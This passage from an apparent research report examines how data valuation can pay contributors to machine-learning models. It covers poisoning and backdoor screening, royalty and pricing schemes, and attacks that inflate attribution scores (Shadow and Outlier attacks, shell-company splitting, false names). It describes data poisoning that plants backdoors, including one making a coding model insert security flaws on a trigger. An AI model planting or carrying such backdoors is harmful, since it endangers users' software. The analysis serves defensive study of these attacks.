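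Once investigators know the trigger, they can look for the attack's source by using its success rate as the utility. A positive score then identifies data that strengthens the attack because, as Deng and colleagues explain, the sign shows whether data supports the measured behaviour. In the original example, B would get all 90 points. If the backdoor also needed A's clean data, A and B would each get 45, so a high score alone would not prove that a contributor had supplied poisoned data.

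### Screening before valuation

Another reply is to remove poison before calculating any values. Dey and Islam tested this against FLIP with a check that compares each image's label with those of its 20 most similar images. Changing only the features used to measure similarity raised the AUC from 0.546, with features from the poisoned model, to 0.967, with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. KNN-Shapley also uses features to measure similarity, so the choice of features could matter there too.

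Better detection did not always make the final model safer. Confident Learning, a method for finding wrong labels, had a higher AUC than Dey and Islam's main check on two of four attacks. But an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining with Confident Learning as with their check. Beyond a certain point, removing more poison also stopped lowering the attack's success rate. Researchers who test valuation methods only by how well they rank poisoned examples could therefore recommend the wrong method.

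The main check removed the backdoor in one case by deleting 6% of the data, while the established defence SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. In three harder cases, about a quarter of the attack survived. The remaining poison would enter the valuation and might still earn credit. An attacker who knew about the check could also choose labels that were harder to detect.

Screening can fail suddenly as the amount of poison grows. The combined detector in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) had an AUC of 0.968 on CIFAR10 with 1% of the data poisoned and 0.963 with 5%, but only 0.545 with 10%. The ten classes were originally equal in size, and the poison was added to one of them. At 10%, it made up half of that class, so it was no longer an unusual minority.

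Han and colleagues instead use a small set of examples that experts have checked, including some confirmed as poisoned. Their method, SAGE, trains a model on a separate dataset to recognise similarity, then classifies each new example by its similarity to the checked ones. In tests against attacks that used correctly labelled images and no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR10 images and discarded less than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

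Confirmed poisoned examples give SAGE an advantage over methods that rely only on a trusted clean set. Those methods can also break down if a little poison gets into that set. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test of five such defences, whose performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A company using SAGE still has to find and verify its first poisoned examples, which is difficult for a new attack.

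### Pooling evidence by contributor

Pooling evidence by contributor helped in Zahn and colleagues' test with simulated suppliers of digit images. To see when it helps most, they varied the mix of obvious wrong labels and subtle ones, where the wrong label came from a similar-looking class. The detectability column shows how strongly high training loss correlated with wrong labels. The improvement columns compare judging examples one by one with judging whole contributors.

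| Share of wrong labels that were subtle | Detectability | Improvement, examples | Improvement, contributors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 57.5% | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 51.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 33.7% | 85.4% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 25.1% | 87.3% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 16.7% | 87.8% | 5.3 |

Across all 11 mixes tested, the correlation between detectability and the ratio was −0.93. Judging contributors therefore helped most when individual wrong labels were hardest to detect.

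Counting flags per contributor can expose someone who supplies only poison, but it might miss someone who hides a little poison among honest data. Suppose a test flags 5% of honest examples and 15% of poisoned ones. An honest contributor of 1,000 examples would get about 50 flags, while one who supplied only poison would get about 150. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. But a contributor who hid 30 poisoned examples among 970 honest ones would get about 53 flags, which is well within the normal range for honest contributors.

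Pooling therefore works best against contributors whose data is mostly bad. But a backdoor, which Zahn and colleagues did not test, may need only a small share of poisoned examples. Adding up Shapley values by contributor has the same weakness, because credit for clean examples can hide the harm done by poisoned ones.

### Trust weights

To address this, Zahn and colleagues give less weight to data from distrusted sources. In their Wine experiments with simulated credentials, 99.2% of the samples that ANML kept were clean, compared with 85.1% when it used gradient consistency alone. When 40% of the data was bad, the final model's error was 12.1%, compared with 27.4% for gradient consistency alone. With no bad data, ANML's error was 2.9%, slightly worse than the 1.9% from using all the data.

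These results support using trust to decide which data to train on, if the credentials are reliable, but they don't support Zahn and colleagues' claim that ANML's weights prevent low-quality samples from receiving positive attribution. The softmax blend gives every sample a positive weight, so a poisoned sample still receives credit unless the developer also drops it.

Multiplying Shapley values by trust weights doesn't change their sign either. With a weight of 0.1, B, the backdoor supplier, would still earn 1.1 points. The Priority-Aware Shapley Value uses trust to change the joining order instead. Always counting B last can lower its value from 11 to 2, but not below zero, because B's data improves clean accuracy in either order. If B has a good reputation, the market might not count it last.

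## What happens when contributors are paid by their scores

When contributors are paid by their scores, they can profit by raising them. Some ways of doing this damage the model, but others leave it working normally, so checking only its accuracy would not reveal them. The rule that converts scores into money can also cause problems even when every contributor is honest.

### Royalties for copyright owners

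Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that developers train on copyrighted work in return for a share of their revenue. Accuracy can't serve as the utility here, because a request for a painting has no single right answer. Their utility instead measures how likely a coalition's model is to produce the particular output that a customer received. For an output $x$,

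$$v(S;x)=\log_2\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}.$$

Here $p_S(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under a model trained with coalition $S$'s data, and $p_\varnothing(x)$ is its probability under a baseline model, such as one trained only on public-domain work. A coalition scores 1 bit if it doubles the output's probability and 3 bits if it multiplies it by eight.

Each owner's royalty is proportional to the owner's Shapley value $\phi_i$, with negative values counted as zero:

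$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\phi_j,0)}.$$

Suppose A's paintings make a picture eight times as likely, B's make it twice as likely, and both together make it 16 times as likely. Their Shapley values are 3 and 1, so A gets 75% of the royalty and B gets 25%. If C's paintings halve the probability when added to any coalition, C's value is −1, but C pays nothing.

The developer also keeps part of the revenue. To calculate a fair cut, Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a player without whom every coalition scores zero. In this report's first example, A's data scores 10 alone, B's scores 20 and the two together score 40. Adding the developer as a third player gives the developer 18.3, A 8.3 and B 13.3. The developer's cut grows when owners can replace one another. If ten owners all hold the same data, the developer gets ten elevenths of the total.

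They tested the shares with four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt), logos from four brands and five collections of text. For each group, they first trained a model without the owners' data, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of that data. Owners generally got the largest shares for outputs that resembled their own work. When the target text was a medical abstract, a collection of such abstracts had the highest value, full medical papers also scored well, Wikipedia had a small positive value, and European Parliament proceedings had a negative one.

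The shares therefore track resemblance, but they don't show how much the owners' data as a whole contributed to an output. For logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four brands had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as correct, since no brand had a special claim. But the formula pays out the whole royalty even if all the owners' data together made the output only slightly more likely. When the target was simple mathematics problems, only Wikipedia clearly had a positive value, so it would have received nearly the whole royalty. A developer could avoid this by making the royalty grow with the total number of bits.

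This utility can also pay a poisoner for the harm they cause. Suppose a supplier's data contains a backdoor that makes a coding model insert a security flaw whenever a request contains a trigger. The data made the flawed output much more likely, so the supplier earns most of the royalty on it. The age of data affects royalties only through demand. For example, a painter's early work keeps earning as long as customers ask for that style.

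A commercial service could not calculate a Shapley value for each of its millions of daily outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating each data owner's average share from a random sample of outputs and using those averages to divide the day's income. This works if an output's price is unrelated to the owners' shares in it. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, since a small owner's royalty would be tiny and randomness in training could distort it.

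### Prices set by buyers' gains

*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses data values to set a price before a sale, unlike royalties, which divide the money afterward. In an earlier version, *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (2025), each buyer estimates how much a dataset would improve its model, using influence functions or similar shortcuts instead of Shapley values. The most a buyer will pay depends on this gain and its remaining budget. The seller then chooses the price that brings in the most total revenue.

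Suppose one buyer would pay up to 10 for a dataset and another up to 6. The seller charges 6 and earns 12 from two sales. If the second buyer's budget falls to 4, the seller earns more by charging 10 and selling only to the first. The price rises from 6 to 10, although the data improves both buyers' models as much as before. A price can therefore depend on data values without being proportional to them.

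Sellers enter this market one at a time, and their order also affects prices because buyers compare each new dataset with what they can already get. A seller who arrives late with data like an earlier seller's can charge little for it, even if both datasets are equally old.

Buyers with bargaining power could insist on lower prices. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would hurt buyers in the long run, because underpaid sellers leave the market. In the earlier version, each underpayment reduces the chance that a seller stays, and these chances multiply. If a seller has an 80% chance of staying after each low payment, the chance of staying through ten is about 11%. In simulated markets for data on mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning, fairshare prices raised sellers' earnings and gave buyers better performance per dollar.

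This argument holds only if sellers can afford to leave. An annotator with no other income might accept low pay for years. The earlier version also assumes that buyers and sellers know one another's valuations and budgets, which companies usually keep private.

### Equal revenue, unequal pay

A platform that sells data to many buyers decides whose datasets each buyer gets. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) point out in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* that different choices can earn the platform the same revenue but pay the sellers very different amounts.

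Paying by Shapley value gives sellers of equally useful data equal payments only if the platform includes them all. Suppose a buyer will pay 10 for either of two such datasets or for both together. If the platform delivers both, each seller gets 5. If it delivers only one, that dataset's seller gets 10 and the other seller gets nothing.

Joseph and colleagues propose that the platform maximise its revenue while paying each seller at least an agreed minimum. They prove this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. It stays NP-hard even if all buyers are the same type and all sellers have the same minimum.

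They also give a faster approximate method for data with diminishing returns, but both the revenue and the sellers' payments can fall short of their targets by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. The guarantee doesn't cover datasets worth more together than separately. Someone would still have to choose the minimum payments, and sellers would have a reason to exaggerate what they need.

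### Small changes that raise a score

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) comes from a different team than the royalty proposal. It studies a developer who updates a model regularly and buys new data each time. For each validation example, the developer pays a fixed sum for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores. A dishonest supplier starts with real examples and slightly changes everything except their labels to earn more of these payments.

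A supplier could inflate its scores with either of two attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the supplier knows what kind of data the developer uses and trains imitation models on similar data. It then adjusts each example to increase its estimated influence on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the supplier only needs to query the developer's current model. It changes each example until the model becomes less confident of the correct label. This makes the example unusual, and many scoring methods give unusual examples a lot of influence.

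The table shows the supplier's share of all payments before and after each attack. TRAK is a faster way to estimate an example's influence on a large model.

| Data | Scoring method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence functions | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| Digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
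| MNIST, larger neural network | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| CIFAR10 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| Shakespeare's text | TRAK | Not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

Random changes of the same size had little effect on MNIST and raised the share on CIFAR10 only to 1.25%, so the attackers' gains came mostly from how they chose the changes. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for influence functions, altering one example in a large dataset barely changes the scores of the others. This helps explain why an attack prepared on the old model still works on the new one.

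Data Shapley was also vulnerable, but less so. In the Outlier Attack, the supplier provided 2.5% of the data and still got less than 2.5% of the payments. Paying only for the top 100 examples may have made all the methods easier to exploit, because a small rise in score can move an example from no payment to full payment. The experiments don't show how much a supplier would gain if payments were proportional to Shapley values.

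### Synthetic data in federated learning

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) attacked the scores of whole clients in federated learning. Ten clients each held about 3,000 images covering only some of the classes. The attacker was the client with the lowest Shapley-based score.

The attacker used an existing image generator to make images of classes missing from its own data. In each round, it adjusted these images so that training on them would change the shared model in about the same direction and by about the same amount as the previous round had. It then trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images and sent the result to the server. This moved the attacker from last place to between second and seventh. Each cell below gives the attacker's new rank, then the shared model's accuracy without and with the attack.

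| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2nd, 76.8% → 77.6% | 6th, 70.1% → 77.2% | 4th, 71.6% → 69.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6th, 73.1% → 72.2% | 7th, 64.5% → 60.1% | 5th, 73.2% → 69.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6th, 84.1% → 81.2% | 7th, 75.7% → 77.7% | 6th, 83.5% → 81.1% |

The changes in the model's accuracy range from a loss of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 7.1. Gao and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, which is fair for most of these cases. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while picking a client at random would have caught it in 10%.

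The attacker's higher score may partly reflect a real contribution, since its synthetic images covered classes missing from its own data. A company that wants only a better model might be happy to pay for these images, but a hospital consortium that pays for records of real patients would not. Because the utility doesn't depend on where the data came from, it can't reflect this difference.

Copying the direction of the last update, without any synthetic images, also helped. In a separate comparison, copying alone moved the last-ranked client to seventh place, and the full attack moved it to fourth. Clients already near the top gained little from the attack.

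### Splitting a dataset among shell companies

A supplier can also be paid more for the same data by registering under several names. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. It works when a market treats each supplier as one player and the gains from extra data shrink quickly at first, then more slowly.

Suppose one batch of data scores 24, two equal batches score 36, three score 42 and four score 45. A and B each supply two batches, so each has a Shapley value of 22.5. If B registers its batches under two names, A's value falls to 21 and B's two names get a total of 24. A can return to 22.5 by splitting its own data too, so honest suppliers lose out until they do the same.

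Lee and colleagues repeated the royalty experiment with four brands, each supplying 30 logos. They then split Google's logos into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When the model generated a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each earned a larger total share than Vodafone, although nobody had added or removed an image.

The proposed remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, treats each example as a player and pays a supplier the sum of its examples' values. In the batch example, A and B get 22.5 each however they register their data. In the logo experiment, the shares hardly changed after the split.

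Valuing a group at the sum of its examples' Shapley values is provably the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom, faithfulness. Faithfulness requires a group's value to stay the same however the remaining data is divided into groups. Suppose every example outside a supplier's group is registered separately. If the supplier then registers its own examples separately, faithfulness keeps everyone else's value the same. Efficiency keeps the total the same, so the group's value must equal the sum of its examples' values. The original four axioms determine those individual values.

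The drawback of this protection is that suppliers no longer count as equal players. Suppose a task needs three records, two from A and one from B, and fewer than three are useless. The usual rule for groups gives A and B half each because the task needs both, while the faithful rule gives A two thirds. The faithful rule also doesn't define what counts as one record, so a publisher might earn more by submitting a book as 20 chapters.

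Working with individual examples also takes more computation. Lee and colleagues reduce it with an algorithm that estimates a group's total directly. For a group that holds a fixed share of $n$ examples, the number of scores needed grows roughly as $n(\log n)^3$, compared with about $n^2$ for adding up separate estimates. Very small coalitions still need scores, so Lee and colleagues suggest padding them with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels.

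### False names and duplicates

The faithful rule assumes the data stays the same, but a supplier who adds duplicates changes it. Lee and colleagues say that defending against copiers and shell companies at the same time is still an open problem.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases. In their counterexample, A and B create a value of 1 together and nothing separately, so each gets 1/2. If A splits its data between two names and the task needs all of it, there are three essential players who get 1/3 each, so A's total rises to 2/3.

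With $n$ essential suppliers, one who splits into $k$ names multiplies its payment by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

Charging for each extra name limits how many a supplier will add. In the two-supplier case, A's second name adds 1/6 to its payment and a third adds another 1/12. If every extra name costs 0.1, A will buy one but not two.

The Banzhaf value removes the temptation to split if the market pays the raw values, because A gets 1/2 with one or two names and 3/8 with three. But those values no longer add up to 1 after a split. If A uses two names and the market rescales the values to pay out the full amount, each of the three names in the market gets 1/3, so A again gets 2/3.

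Burnat and Davidson propose grouping the data before valuing it. Their method works in four steps:

1. Link examples that appear to be copies or close variants, using evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity scores or source records.
2. Replace each cluster of linked examples with a standard version, so that extra copies don't affect training.
3. Calculate Shapley values, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
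4. Divide each cluster's value among the people who submitted its examples.

They prove that an owner gains nothing from using false names if the names leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the fourth step gives the owner the same total share under any number of names. Equal division among names fails the second condition. If A and B each have one name in a cluster and A adds two more, A's share rises from one half to three quarters.

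A simulation tested the method with eight suppliers, each with 60 examples. The table shows the attacker's payment as a multiple of what it would have been paid if it had behaved honestly.

| Attack | Shapley value per name | Clusters from source records | Clusters from true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split data among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Submit exact duplicates under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
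| Submit near-duplicates under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supply wrong labels | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Clustering made duplicates unprofitable but had no effect on splitting a dataset without duplication, because the parts share no examples that could link them. Detecting a split requires other evidence, such as proof of identity or links between accounts.

Linking too many examples can make things worse. When the market treated examples with a similarity of just 0.85 as copies, it merged independent suppliers, which let a supplier who split its data earn 1.84 times its honest payment. The right threshold depends on the data. On CIFAR10, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped near-duplicates. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but a higher one let the attacker earn as much as 1.78 times the honest payment.

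Clustering doesn't identify who made the original, either. If one supplier copies another's dataset and the market divides the cluster's share equally, the copier still gets half, as under the ordinary Shapley value. The method stops suppliers from multiplying their own share, but preventing them from taking another supplier's share requires reliable ownership records. Burnat and Davidson also exclude poisoning from their guarantees.

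They suggest removing duplicates by clustering, then paying each supplier the sum of its clusters' Shapley values. This would combine their defence with the faithful rule, as long as each cluster has a clear owner.

### How developers pay in practice

Companies mostly pay for data through negotiated licences. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025, updated October 2026) lists individual agreements, partnerships and collective licences. Payment can also come through courts and settlements. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over books downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 per book, regardless of how much each book improved a model.

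It is unclear whether any current licence or settlement divides money by marginal contribution. The royalty and pricing schemes above are still proposals, supported by proofs, simulations and experiments on small models. *WIPO's AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a November 2026 meeting of the World Intellectual Property Organization identified three problems: missing records about works, inadequate reporting of how AI systems use them, and unreliable attribution. These problems would need to be fixed before a market could pay many small contributors by their scores.

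Licensing also reaches few people. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that deals are mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, and that even a well-functioning market could not cover most training content. It proposes a collective payment scheme for the European Union. Some collecting societies, which license many creators' work together, already offer AI licences. *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether those in the Nordic countries comply with EU rules.

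Even an accurate score might not get money to the person who did the work. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper that warns that licence fees go to rightsholders such as publishers and record labels, who may not be the authors. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI companies and rights to continuing payments that authors would keep after selling their copyright.

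The economist Joshua Gans has proposed measuring the creator's loss instead of the model's gain. Under his proposal, as described in *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026), developers could train on any work without permission, and creators whose losses passed a threshold could claim the profits they would have made without the AI. A novelist whose books contributed little to a model could receive a large sum if readers switched to AI-written novels, while a chemist whose data was essential might receive nothing. Brinsa objects that creators would have to pay experts to prove their losses before receiving any money.

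An Australian parliamentary committee has backed paying creators whose work trains AI. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) argues that this support leaves the hard question unanswered.

### Choosing the utility and the size of the payment

Any scheme that pays by score needs someone to choose the utility function. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the models and the validation data, but it could choose a function that favours certain suppliers. In the royalty scheme, contributors would also need to agree on the baseline model. If the baseline was already trained on similar paintings, a painter's data adds fewer bits and may earn less.

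The parties also have to decide how much money to divide. Shapley values give each owner's share of a royalty, but 60% of a small royalty can be less than 20% of a large one. One way to set the total is to add the developer as a player, though this favours the developer when owners hold similar data. Owners could avoid this by bargaining collectively. If ten owners of the same data license it only as a group, neither the group nor the developer can earn anything from it without the other, so the developer's share falls from ten elevenths to one half.

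### Deciding whether to charge for negative values

Counting negative values as zero protects honest contributors from fines. Without that protection, few hospitals would join, because they could be fined for accurate records. The Nottingham health centre's data, for example, had a negative value for predicting colon cancer, probably because its patients were unusual.

But the zero floor gives contributors another reason to split their data. Suppose a supplier has one batch worth 6 and another worth −2, and these values don't depend on how it registers them. The supplier is credited with 4 if it registers both batches under one name, but with 6 if it uses a separate name for each, because the market counts the −2 as zero. Even the Faithful Group Shapley Value stops protecting against splitting if the market adds up the values of each name's examples and then applies the floor to the total.

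The floor can also turn estimation errors into payments. If a useless dataset is equally likely to get an estimated value of +1 or −1, its owner gets credit for 0.5 on average, and someone who submits 100 such datasets under different names gets credit for about 50. A market could reduce this by paying only for values clearly above the sampling error, but small honest contributors would then often get nothing.

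Another option is to set ordinary negative values to zero and require a deposit that a supplier loses only for proven misconduct. This separates the penalty from the score, so a supplier is penalized for planting a backdoor but not for having unusual patients. However, it requires a way to prove misconduct, and a large deposit would exclude poorer contributors.

### Revising payments

A single payment gives the seller certainty, while a royalty adjusts as demand changes and other contributors join. A contract could combine them, with a guaranteed sum at the start and a royalty for each year the data still improves the model.

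A company may discover poisoning after it has paid the contributors. In the earlier example, the backdoor supplier B earned 11 of the 42 points on clean accuracy, but its value was −7 once the company penalised the backdoor. If the company had held back a quarter of each payment, it could keep 2.75 of B's 11 points but would have to recover the other 8.25 from B. Holding back more money, or holding it for longer, protects the company better but also makes honest contributors wait for their money.

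The contract should specify in advance what can trigger a revision. An outsider can check a newly discovered backdoor or a false ownership claim, because both are facts about the data. But the developer chooses the performance metric, so applying a new one to past payments would let the developer take money back from contributors who kept the agreement.

### Appeals

A contributor might dispute the identity or ownership records, the calculation or the choice of utility function, and each dispute needs different evidence. A photographer whose pictures the market has merged with someone else's could produce the original files. Someone who suspects a sampling error could ask for the scores to be recalculated with new random orders. An objection to the utility function is harder to resolve after the scores are known, because changing the function would also change everyone else's payment.

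Recalculating scores is practical only if the developer has kept the models it trained on different coalitions of data owners. With four owners, it needs to keep 16 models, which it can use to score any number of disputed outputs. With 20 owners, an exact calculation would require about a million models, so the developer could realistically check only a sample of them in an appeal.

Contributors also need enough information to know when to appeal, but the same information can help them manipulate the scores. For example, a supplier planning a Shadow Attack benefits from knowing what kind of data the developer uses for validation. A market operator could publish the payment rule, give each contributor its own score and margin of error, and let an independent reviewer examine the validation examples in private. The reviewer would also need to inspect high-scoring data for signs of tampering,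 because an Outlier Attack requires only access to the model and hiding the validation examples would not stop it.
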